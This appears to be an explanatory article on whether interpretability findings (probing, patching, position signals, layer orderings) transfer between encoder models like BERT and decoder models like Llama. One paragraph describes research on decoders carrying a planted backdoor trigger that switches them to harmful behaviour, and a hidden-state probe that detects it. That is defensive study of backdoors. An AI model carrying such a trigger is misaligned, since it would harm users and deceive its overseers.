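# How well interpretability findings transfer between encoder and decoder language models

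## Encoders, decoders and the methods for looking inside them

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Almost all current ones are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and most are either encoders or decoders. An encoder, such as Google's BERT (2018), takes in a whole passage at once, so every word can affect how the model represents every other word. A decoder, such as the GPT and Llama models, works from left to right, so its representation of each word can depend only on that word and the ones before it. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside such networks. Much of the early interpretability work on transformers examined BERT, but the chatbots and agents that people use today run on decoders. Researchers still only partly know how much of what they learned from one kind of model holds for the other.

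### Inside a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token to a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer outputs one vector per token position, called a hidden state. Nearly all the methods below read or alter hidden states.

Each layer adds two things to the hidden state. Writing $h_\ell$ for the hidden states after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard layer as

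$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The first addition comes from the attention block, which moves information between positions using several attention heads. At each position, a head compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector from every position it can attend to, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and averages the "value" vectors from those positions using these weights. The second addition comes from the feed-forward block (the MLP in the formula), which applies the same function to each position separately. Because layers only add to the hidden state, it is the sum of what earlier components added, and researchers can ask what each contributed. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

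Attention is therefore the one place where the difference between encoder and decoder can enter. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a decoder's head adds the following at position $i$:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV},$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$, $a_{i,j}$ the attention weight and $W_{OV}$ a learned matrix. Remove the condition $j \le i$, so that $j$ runs over the whole text, and the formula describes an encoder.

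### Three architectures and two training objectives

Take the sentence "The bank was muddy", with one token per word.

| Hidden state at | Words it can draw on in an encoder | Words it can draw on in a decoder |
|---|---|---|
| The | The, bank, was, muddy | The |
| bank | The, bank, was, muddy | The, bank |
| was | The, bank, was, muddy | The, bank, was |
| muddy | The, bank, was, muddy | The, bank, was, muddy |

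In the sentence "The bank was muddy", only the last word shows that "bank" means a river bank. An encoder can represent that meaning at "bank" itself, but a decoder can't, however many layers it has, because its hidden state at "bank" would be the same if the sentence continued "was closed for the holiday". A researcher who looks for a word's sense at the word's own position may therefore find it in BERT, miss it in Llama, and wrongly conclude that Llama does not represent it.

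The third architecture, the encoder-decoder, combines the two. When Google's T5 translates the sentence into French, its encoder reads the English in both directions and its decoder writes "La rive était boueuse" from left to right. At each step, the decoder uses the French written so far and, through a link called cross-attention, the whole English sentence.

Each architecture usually has its own training objective, though the two are separate choices. A masked language model such as BERT learns to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides, as in "The ___ was muddy". An autoregressive model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, such as "bank" from "The", then "was" from "The bank".

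For some years masked training stayed at modest sizes while autoregressive models grew enormously, but masked diffusion models now use it at large scale. BERT's training hides a fixed share of the tokens. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) instead hide a random share of each training text, from none to all of it. The model can generate text because it has learned to fill everything from a single gap to a blank passage. Their model, iLLaDA, begins an answer as a block of masks, predicts all the masked tokens at once, keeps the predictions with the highest probability and repeats this for the rest. It has about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), attends in both directions and was trained on 12 trillion tokens.

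Other teams have gone further by converting finished decoders. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) reached 100 billion parameters this way in *LLaDA2.0*. They started from a model that handles one token at a time, widened the block of tokens it fills in jointly to 4,096, trained at that width, and then shrank the block to a small size such as 32. The finished model is bidirectional within a block and left-to-right between blocks, whereas BERT is bidirectional across its whole input. Thakoor (2026), in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, describes a conversion of Google's Gemma 4 that refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and can still generate one token at a time with little loss. (Thakoor uses the broader term "discrete diffusion".) These models remain exceptions, and Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, still calls modern language models "by and large" autoregressive.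 But they give interpretability researchers bidirectional models of about the same size and age as the decoders they want to compare, which researchers had lacked for years.

### Reading hidden states, changing them, and eliciting knowledge

A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a model's hidden states without changing the model. To find out whether BERT distinguishes nouns from verbs, they run a labelled text through it, collect the hidden state at each word, fit the classifier on one part of the text and score it on another. Most probes are linear, which means they only take weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state. A high score shows that the property can be read from the hidden states, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

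A high score doesn't always reflect the hidden state either. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that does well by learning to match the word "walk" with the tag "verb", without picking up any grammar. To measure this effect, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to every distinct word in a corpus and trained the same probe on these tags. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, a recurrent network that came shortly before BERT, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one extra nonlinear layer scored almost the same on real tags, 97.3%, but 92.8%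 on random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5.

Hewitt and Liang also found that selectivity can rank layers differently from accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but clearly worse selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Comparisons between architectures have the same problem. If word identity is easier to read from one model than from the other, raw accuracy will overstate how well that model encodes the property being probed.

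*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions selectivity as a way to compare probes. It tests a probe that works through prompts, which scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the paper, yet another of the paper's experiments pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes the problem to the assumption behind control tasks that hidden states cannot carry any information about random labels, so the probe alone must account for the control score. But each word always gets the same random label, and hidden states do carry word identity, so they can carry information about the labels. It seems safest to treat selectivity as a correction for memorised vocabulary and to be wary of using it as a general ranking of probes.

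To learn whether a model uses what a probe can read, researchers intervene: they change a hidden state in the middle of the computation and measure the effect on the output. One way is to erase. Amnesic probing, as Barez and colleagues describe it, takes the direction $w$ that a probe has found and removes the hidden state's component along it,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

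If performance drops after a direction is erased, something along that direction mattered. Activation patching copies part of a hidden state from a run on one input into a run on another, to test whether the output changes accordingly. Steering adds a vector to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. Negative results are harder to interpret than positive ones. Erasure may change nothing because the model holds the same information elsewhere, though a change may also come from damage to a neighbouring property. Comparing architectures is harder still, because an intervention needs an output to measure. Studies of decoders commonly use the next token, but an encoder offers only its masked slots or an added classifier, and a diffusion model fills several positions at once.

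Knowledge elicitation tries to get an answer from a model's hidden states that its text may not give. A model can state a falsehood because similar ones are common in its training data, even while its hidden states separate true statements from false ones. Contrast-consistent search looks for that separation without labels. Barez and colleagues describe a related case from 2024, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues examined decoders with a planted trigger that switched them from normal to harmful behaviour. The team took the average hidden state for "yes" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, subtracted the average for "no" answers, and used the resulting direction as a detector. It sorted triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor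 the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that the two groups lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The same concern applies to elicitation in general, because a direction that sorts statements well may not represent truth or intent.

### Why the question arises

BERT's release prompted so much research on its internals that the field became known as BERTology. In their 2024 primer, Ferrando and colleagues observed that earlier surveys had concentrated on encoders like BERT, and they focused their own on decoders. They add in a footnote that most of the insights "remain relevant" for encoder-only and encoder-decoder models, though this is more of a working assumption than a result. Barez and colleagues are more cautious, observing that researchers developed and tested today's methods mostly on autoregressive transformers. They list transfer to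 other designs, including diffusion models, as an open problem.

Interpretability methods changed along with the models. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang et al., 2025) sorts techniques for explaining language models by architecture. In its summary table, all eight entries for encoders concern BERT and cover probes, attention displays and ways of scoring the importance of input words. The eight entries for decoders lean towards prompting, in-context learning and the search for internal circuits, and include no classifier probes. The table is only a selection, and many researchers do probe decoders. But it helps explain why older and newer findings are so hard to compare, because researchers were often studying different questions in the two kinds of model.

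### Three senses of transfer

Whether a finding "transfers" depends on what one takes the finding to be. In the weakest sense, a method transfers if it still works on the new kind of model. Control tasks have transferred in this sense. Hewitt and Liang devised them for ELMo, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies them to two decoders, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from the model's written-out reasoning will succeed when patched in elsewhere. The easy shortcut for these probes is a state's position in the chain of reasoning, whereas for Hewitt and Liang's it was a word's identity, so one of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat that control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on LLaMA and 0.263 on Qwen. This sense of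 transfer allows the controls to be adapted and the probes refitted for each new model.

Pattern transfer is a stricter standard that requires the same regularity to appear. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, looked for attention heads that attend from each token to the one just before it in four Pythia decoders of 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each. The heads emerged at very similar points in training across seeds, and at slightly less similar points across sizes. In larger models they appeared earlier, developed faster and became more pronounced. Trott points out that this measures where the heads attend but does not establish their function.

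Mechanism transfer requires that the same internal computation produce the regularity. The usual example is the induction head. Given "Ada Lovelace met Babbage, and Ada", an induction head finds the earlier "Ada" and copies the token that followed it, which makes "Lovelace" more likely. It depends on a second head, in an earlier layer, that gives each token information about the one before it. To show that another model has this mechanism, one would want to find both heads, connected in the same way, and show that disabling them impairs the model in the same way. Trott proposes five ways two circuits might correspond: their function, when they develop in training, the layers where they sit, their relations to other components, and the configuration of their weights. Induction circuits match well across models on the first four, and Trott knows of no study of the fifth.

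A mechanism found in one model can exist in another even if the two models represent information with different vectors. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where separately trained models learn the same algorithms, from strong universality, where their representations also converge. They find the weak claim better supported. Two models can also show the same layer-by-layer pattern for different reasons, so a matching pattern does not prove that they share a mechanism.

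### What a comparison of released models mixes together

BERT and Llama differ in many ways besides the direction of attention. The most obvious is size. The larger version of BERT has roughly 340 million parameters, and LLaMA 3.1 8B has more than twenty times as many. Trott found that size alone changes when a simple attention pattern appears and how strong it gets, even within a single family of decoders.

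Training data differ just as widely, even among models closer in size. Nie and colleagues list 2.3 trillion training tokens for LLaDA, 12 trillion for its successor iLLaDA and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model. Tokenizers vary too. LLaDA's vocabulary has 126,464 entries and iLLaDA's has 155,136. A word that is one token in one model may be three in another, so a researcher probing the second model must choose which token's hidden state represents the word. In a decoder, only the last of the three tokens can draw on the whole word.

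Models released in different years also differ in smaller design choices. Early transformers normalised their hidden states after each block, and recent ones do it before. Many recent models also replace the single feed-forward block with a set of "experts" and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues warn that patching a hidden state in such a model can change which experts later layers use, which makes the result of the intervention harder to interpret.

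Fine-tuning may be the easiest confound to overlook. On the benchmarks that Nie and colleagues report, iLLaDA and Qwen2.5 score about the same before instruction tuning, averaging 63.9 and 63.3. Afterwards Qwen2.5 leads by 77.1 to 67.1. Nie and colleagues attribute most of that gap to the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 received and iLLaDA did not, and they acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a fully matched comparison. Someone who compared only the tuned versions might attribute the gap to bidirectional attention instead. A converted model avoids several of these problems because it shares its size and most of its training with the decoder it came from. But Bie and colleagues intended their conversion to preserve the original model's "representational geometry", so any similarity between the two models may simply be carried over from the original.

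## What attention direction and training objective predict

A researcher can work out some differences between encoders and decoders before running any probes. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) divides the problem a language model has to solve into the training task, the distribution of training text and the model's architecture. Encoders and decoders differ by design in their training task and architecture.

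The causal mask is the rule that position $i$ can attend only to positions $j \le i$. It is unrelated to the mask tokens that replace some of the words in BERT's training text.

### What each loss trains a hidden state to do

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the tokens of a text and $h_i$ the final hidden state at position $i$. Both kinds of model use the output matrix, which holds a vector $e_w$ for each token $w$, to turn that state into probabilities:

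$$p_i(w) = \frac{\exp(e_w^\top h_i)}{\sum_{w'} \exp(e_{w'}^\top h_i)}.$$

The losses differ in which positions they score and in which token counts as the right answer. The next-token loss scores each position on the token that follows it:

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \log p_i(x_{i+1}).$$

The masked loss, which Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, write out in much this form, scores only the set $\mathcal{M}$ of hidden positions, each on the token that used to be there:

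$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \log p_i(x_i).$$

Differentiating the loss shows which way training pushes a hidden state. In a decoder, the push on $h_i$ is

$$e_{x_{i+1}} - \sum_w p_i(w)\, e_w,$$

which points towards the vector of the token that actually comes next and away from the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's own predictions. At a hidden position in an encoder, $x_i$ replaces $x_{i+1}$, so the push is towards the missing word itself. At a visible word in an encoder, the final state gets no push at all, because the loss has no term for that position and no later layer reads it.

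Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, softened this a little because mask tokens don't appear in the text used for fine-tuning. They chose 15% of tokens for prediction, replaced 80% of those with mask tokens and 10% with random tokens, and left the last 10% unchanged. The loss therefore also covers some positions where a word is visible. These are about 3% of all positions, or roughly one visible word in 29. A probe on BERT's last layer usually reads the states at visible words, a kind of state that the loss rarely scored.

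Earlier layers are different because attention carries their states to other positions. A decoder's middle-layer state at position $i$ contributes to the prediction of token $i+1$ and to the predictions at every later position. An encoder's state at a visible word mainly helps predict masked words elsewhere. The blog post *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the logit lens as a way to read middle layers, describes a trade-off that only the decoder has, in which using more layers on something that resembles the current token leaves fewer layers to turn it into the next token.

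Masked diffusion models keep the masked loss but hide a random share $t$ of each text, as iLLaDA does. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, divided the loss by $t$ when they trained iLLaDA's predecessor, LLaDA. With that weighting, the expected loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the text, so the model is a proper generative model. The loss covers half the tokens on average, compared with 15% in BERT, but still excludes all visible tokens.

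The losses also differ in which direction they teach associations. If the training text says "The capital of France is Paris", the next-token loss trains a decoder to produce "Paris" from "France" but never "France" from "Paris". The masked loss trains both, depending on which word is hidden. This fits the "reversal curse", in which autoregressive models that have learned a fact in one order often fail when asked for it in the other. Nie and colleagues found that LLaDA performed about equally well in both directions and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse. GPT-4o differed from LLaDA in far more than its loss, so LLaDA's even performance is better evidence than the comparison between the two models.

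An encoder can't usefully train on the next-token loss, because the state at each word could attend to the next word and copy it. Devlin and colleagues describe this as letting each word indirectly "see itself". A model with a causal mask can train on either the next-token loss or the masked loss. Early comparisons changed both attention and loss at once. The smaller BERT was the same size as OpenAI's first GPT and had nearly the same architecture apart from attention, and it averaged 79.6 against GPT's 75.1 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. But BERT also trained on the masked loss and on a second task, judging whether one sentence really followed another, so bidirectional attention may not explain the whole gap.

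### "The old man the boats"

Psycholinguists call "The old man the boats" a garden-path sentence because most readers first take "the old man" to be a person, then have to start again with "the old" as old people and "man" as a verb meaning to crew. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) uses such sentences to test networks. If a network assigns a very low probability to the word that rules out the initial reading, it had been favoring that reading.

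Suppose a researcher wants to read from the hidden state at "man" whether the word is a verb. As with "bank" in "The bank was muddy", a decoder's state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ depends only on the tokens so far:

$$h_{\ell,i} = F_\ell(x_1, \dots, x_i).$$

"Man" is a verb in "The old man the boats" and a noun in "The old man slept." Both sentences start with the same three words, so a decoder's states at "man" are identical at every layer, and any probe must give the same answer for both. If a test set pairs each verb sentence with a noun sentence that starts the same way, no probe can score above 50% at that word, regardless of the size of the probe or the model.

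The shortest possible case is a shared first token. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B eight prompts that began with the same start-of-text token. The hidden states at that token did not vary across prompts at any layer they measured, but those at the next position, where the prompts differed, did vary.

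A decoder can still represent the fact that "man" might be a verb. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses garden-path sentences partly to test whether Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b hold one reading or several while the ambiguity lasts. A probe at "man" might recover how likely each reading is, but not which one the rest of the sentence will confirm.

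It takes surprisingly long for the text to settle the matter:

| Text so far | An ending that makes "man" a noun | An ending that makes "man" a verb |
|---|---|---|
| The old man | slept. | the boats. |
| The old man the | nurse helped went home. | boats. |
| The old man the boats | rescued was cold. | (a full stop) |
| The old man the boats. | none | already complete |

The second "the" is good evidence for the verb, and a probe at that token could beat chance. Only the full stop makes it certain. So a decoder can represent the answer, but only at a later token than the one the answer is about.

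In "The old man the boats.", "man" is a verb. An encoder can draw on the whole sentence at "man" from the first layer. Whether it does depends on training, and the masked loss encourages it. If training hides "man", the state at the gap has to favour a verb. If training hides "boats", reading "man" as a verb makes it easier to guess something that people can crew. In a decoder, the verb reading becomes useful only after the second "the", for example in predicting whether a full stop or another verb follows "boats".

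Reading a decoder at the end of the sentence is therefore a fairer comparison than reading both models at "man", though not a perfect one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) treats the causal mask as a graph of which tokens can attend to which, and points out that "over-squashing", where information from many tokens has to fit into one vector, is worst at the last token. The model also uses that token's vector to predict the next word. A property could be available there in principle but encoded too weakly for a linear probe to find.

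### Word order without position signals

The causal mask hides later words from a decoder, but it also provides a source of information about word order that an encoder lacks. Attention by itself does not account for order, because a head's output is a weighted sum, which is the same whatever the order of its terms. Transformers therefore usually include position encodings, which are extra signals that mark each token's position or the distance between two tokens.

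Without position signals, an encoder treats its input as an unordered collection. It would compute the same hidden state for "dog" in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". It would also compute identical hidden states for two mask tokens in the same text, and therefore make the same predictions for both, even if one replaced a noun and the other a verb.

A decoder without position encodings can do better. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over every position it can reach, and its values are 1 at the start-of-text token and 0 everywhere else. At position $i$ it outputs

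$$\frac{1}{i}\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{i},$$

which is different at every position. In an encoder reading $n$ tokens the same head would output $1/n$ everywhere. That gives away the length of the text, but not where any token stands in it.

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) constructs this head and adds a feed-forward block that converts $1/i$ into $i$, proving that a single causal layer can recover absolute position. The proof requires a recognisable first token and shows only that suitable weights exist. In the paper's experiments, decoders trained without position encodings had attention patterns most similar to those of models with T5's encoding, which uses the distance between tokens.

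A decoder can count the earlier tokens without knowing their order. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, compares the input a, b, c with b, a, c. After one causal layer without position encodings, the state at c is the same for both because it draws on the same three tokens. A second layer can distinguish the two inputs because the state at a draws only on a in the first input, but on both b and a in the second, so c attends to different states. Irie notes that he and his co-workers reported in 2019 that deep decoders do well without position encodings, and that many later papers presented this as a recent discovery.

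In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained decoders with 1.3 billion parameters on part of the Pile, a large English text collection, and encoders based on RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT. They trained four versions of each, one with no position encoding and three that each used a different standard encoding. The table gives perplexity. A perplexity of 13 means as much uncertainty as a choice among 13 equally likely tokens.

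| Position encoding | Decoder | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned vectors | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoidal | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi (penalises distance) | 12.51 | 4.00 |

Results can be compared between rows but not between columns, because filling a gap from the text on both sides is easier than predicting the next token. The decoder did almost as well without position encoding as with learned vectors, while the encoder failed to learn the task without it. Haviv and colleagues changed both the loss and the attention, so the experiment alone doesn't show which was responsible. The symmetry argument holds for any loss, so it attributes the difference to attention.

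Haviv and colleagues then trained probes to predict each token's position, from 0 to 1,023, from the decoders' hidden states. In the decoder without position encodings, the probe did no better than chance at the first layer but could predict position within four layers. By the middle of the network, it did about as well as in the model with learned vectors. All the decoders lost much of this information in their final layers, which they connect with an earlier finding by Voita and colleagues (2019). Haviv and colleagues also shuffled the words before a randomly chosen token, and the loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model relies on word order, but not that it uses the absolute positions the probe predicted.

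The probe's guesses also became less precise further into the text, as expected if the signal resembles $1/i$. The gap between $1/2$ and $1/3$ is about 0.17, whereas the gap between $1/1000$ and $1/1001$ is about a millionth. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) also notes that neighbouring late positions are hard to tell apart, and found that decoders without position encodings did poorly on a task that requires induction heads. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found that models with only a causal mask could learn a preference for the start of a sequence but not for other places. It concludes that the mask creates a bias towards early tokens and does not work as a full position code. The probe's results and these findings could both hold for the same model if late positions are readable but hard for the model to use.

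Most current decoders do have position encodings, usually rotary ones, which rotate queries and keys so that position affects their match only through the distance between the two tokens. The causal mask still matters in these models. Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position helps to predict attention scores once distance is accounted for. When they removed the causal mask from trained models, without retraining, this effect fell to 35% of its original size in Llama-3.2-3B, 12% in Mistral-7B and 9% in Qwen-2.5-3B. They attribute the lost part to the softmax, which makes attention weights sum to one, because under a causal mask it divides by a sum that grows as the text goes on. Most of the effect is in the first 25 tokens. A model trained with a causal mask may behave oddly without one, and they leave open whether their account would hold for a model trained bidirectionally.

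### Directions that only mask tokens use

As a side effect, the masked loss makes the hidden states of mask tokens spread out into many directions as they pass through the layers. Every mask token starts with the same vector, apart from its position signal, but by the last layer each state must yield a prediction for its own missing word, and these predictions vary widely.

Meng and colleagues asked whether mask tokens share directions with ordinary words. They ran about 5 million tokens through RoBERTa-base, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions, once with 15% of tokens masked and once with the text intact. At each layer they counted how many directions it took to capture 90% of the variance. The intact text took fewer in almost every layer, and the gap widened with depth. The gap also appeared when they used BERT's original mix of mask tokens, random words and unchanged words.

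They also prove that if every mask-token state were a weighted sum of the states at real words, repeated attention would make both sets of states converge towards a single direction, and the model could not make its varied predictions at mask tokens. But the proof leaves out the feed-forward blocks and the residual connections, which carry each state forward from layer to layer. Those are large omissions, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the proof.

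The measurements can also be explained another way, because a mixture of two kinds of state will often need more directions than one kind alone, whether or not the words have too few. A training experiment gives more direct evidence. Meng and colleagues kept mask tokens out of the encoder and had a small extra network, discarded after training, predict the missing words from the encoder's output. This closed the gap in directions and raised the average GLUE score from 85.2 to 86.1. Adding the extra network while leaving the mask tokens in the encoder gave 85.1, so the gain came from removing the mask tokens.

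This means that a survey of BERT's hidden states on ordinary text covers only part of the space the model uses. A probe or steering vector fitted on those states may transfer poorly to mask tokens. The same caution probably applies to masked diffusion models, although they use any directions reserved for mask tokens whenever they generate text. *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026) found that in diffusion models that handle images and text, mask-token states lie closer to the average of the vocabulary than random embeddings do, especially when the model generates in few steps. Although this is a different measurement on a different kind of model, it also suggests that mask tokens have a distinct geometry.

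### Five predictions

The causal mask makes some information unavailable, so predictions based on it should hold without exception. Predictions based on the loss could fail in a particular model, because the loss only makes some information more useful than the rest.

1. Properties of a word that depend on later text should be readable at that word in an encoder but not in a decoder. The causal mask drives this. At "man", a decoder probe can do no better than "The old man" allows.

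2. Much of that gap should close if researchers read the decoder at the end of the sentence. Findings about whole statements, such as whether they are true, should also transfer more easily than findings about single words, because a decoder's last token can draw on the entire statement. What matters here is the reading position.

3. Claims about which layer holds a word's identity or grammar should not transfer unchanged. Because of its training objective, a decoder's last layers should give up information about the current token in favour of the next one, and an encoder's visible words are under no such pressure. The closer match for a decoder's last token is an encoder's mask token, since the loss requires a word from both.

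4. Position should be readable in both kinds of model but come from partly different sources, so the pattern would transfer without the mechanism. Removing position encodings should destroy an encoder's knowledge of word order and only weaken a decoder's. The causal mask is again responsible.

5. Fact recall should run mostly in the order of the training text in decoders and in both directions in masked models. This follows from the objective. An intervention that stops a decoder from getting from "France" to "Paris" need not affect the route from "Paris" to "France", while in a masked model the two are more likely to share components.

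## Surveys that run the same probes on many released models

Before neural networks, software for analysing text usually worked in stages. It labelled each word's part of speech, worked out the grammar of the sentence, picked out names, identified who did what to whom (the "semantic roles") and finally linked expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Ada" and "she" (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported that BERT's layers follow roughly the same order, with parts of speech readable earliest and coreference latest.

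If that order comes from language itself, or from training on text in general, Llama should show it too. But the order could also be specific to BERT, or a result of how the researchers measured it.

### How a task gets a layer number

Probing each layer separately doesn't settle where a task belongs, because a property that becomes readable at one layer usually stays readable for several more. Tenney and colleagues got round this in two ways. In the first, a probe takes a weighted average of all the layers and learns the weights along with everything else, so layers with large weights count as the informative ones. In the second, they trained a series of probes, where the probe $P^{(\ell)}$ can use only the layers up to $\ell$, and recorded how much each extra layer helped:

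$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}).$$

The task's expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains. For a BERT with 12 layers,

$$E_{\text{layer}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{12} \ell\, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{12} \Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

Suppose a probe scores 80 on the input vectors alone, 88 with the first layer added, 90 with the second, and no better after that. The gains are 8 and 2, and the expected layer is $(1 \times 8 + 2 \times 2)/10 = 1.2$.

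This number depends on the dataset as well as the model. If the first layers are enough to solve most of a task's examples, the task gets a low number, even if its hard examples need ten layers. Even in the original results, named entities fitted the order poorly.

### What happened to the pipeline

de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the measurements in Dutch. They used four tasks on two 12-layer models: BERTje, a Dutch BERT, and mBERT, which Google trained on 104 languages. Both roughly followed the classical order. But mBERT's most informative layers came earlier than BERTje's on every task, so layer numbers don't transfer cleanly even between two BERTs of the same depth.

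They then examined part-of-speech tagging with 26 probes, one for each model's input vectors and one for each of its layers. Every probe was right on 85% of the test words. On the other 1,720 words, the pattern across layers differed by word class, which is hidden by an average that places part-of-speech tagging at one layer. Scores for closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, rose for about six layers and then held steady. Scores for verbs kept improving for more layers than scores for nouns, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers.

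Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, questioned whether depth is the right thing to look at. Their probe, GridLoc, also takes account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds. Using it, they found regularities stronger than the one between task and layer.

In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) raised the objection that matters most for comparing models. They reproduced the original results on BERT-base, then showed how much those results depend on the choice of examples. For each example they measured the context length, which is the distance between the first and last tokens that the task asks about. This is the length of the name when the task is about a name, and the distance between two words, which can be large, when it is about a grammatical link. When they included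 examples with longer contexts, the expected layer rose for parsing, semantic roles, coreference and a task on the relation between two nouns.

Suppose parsing needs layer 3 for short examples and layer 6 for long ones, while named entities need layer 4 for short examples and layer 7 for long ones. Parsing comes first at either length. But if most parsing examples are long and most named entity examples are short, parsing averages near layer 6 and named entities near layer 4, so parsing appears to come second. Slobodkin and colleagues found this kind of reversal in BERT. Grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every range of context lengths, but a higher one when long dependencies were compared with short named entities.

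A fairer comparison gives both tasks the same mix of lengths. If $P(c \mid t_1)$ is the share of task $t_1$'s examples with context length $c$, the gap between tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$ becomes

$$\sum_c \big( E_{\text{layer}}[c, t_2] - E_{\text{layer}}[c, t_1] \big)\, P(c \mid t_1).$$

This correction made one gap more than 50 times larger, shrank another by 86%, and reversed the order of some pairs of tasks. Allowing each of the seven tasks any mix of lengths produced 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings, so BERT's layers constrain the ranking, but far less than a single list implies.

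Anyone repeating this on a decoder would have to control for reading position as well.

### From eight tasks to two

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which probed 25 models, is the largest attempt to extend this kind of result to modern decoders. Its claims differ between versions. The October 2025 version, titled *Echoes of BERT*, covered eight tasks and reported that the layer hierarchy persists, with grammar in the early layers, entities and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference and relations in the late layers. That would be direct evidence that the pipeline's overall pattern transfers from encoders to decoders.

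The version Li and Subramani published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics covers only two properties, word identity and inflection. Tenney and colleagues included neither property in their stages, so the published results can't confirm or refute the order of those stages. The published version also omits the claim that Llama-like models rediscover the pipeline, which appears only in the October version.

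The eight-task result would also not resolve the problem of context length. If researchers probe every model on the same examples, the same mix of lengths could produce the same order in all of them, regardless of how similar the models are internally.

### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

Word identity means a word's dictionary form, or lemma, so "walk" and "walked" count as the same word. Inflection means its grammatical form, such as past tense or plural. Li and Subramani took sentences that linguists had annotated for both, ran them through 3 encoders, 21 decoders and the encoder-decoder mT5, and trained probes on the hidden states at nouns, verbs and adjectives. If a model split a word into several tokens, they used the hidden state at the last one.

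Their linear probe has an exact solution. With the hidden states as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the correct classes marked in a matrix $Y$, the probe's weights are

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

where $\lambda = 0.01$ discourages very large weights. A second probe adds a nonlinear layer of 64 units. The table gives the linear probe's accuracy in English, in percent, for two encoders and two decoders. Depth runs from the start of each network to its last layer.

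| Model | Property | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (encoder) | Inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large (encoder) | Inflection | 93.9 | 98.2 | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| GPT-2 Small (decoder) | Inflection | 93.9 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 95.6 | 90.9 |
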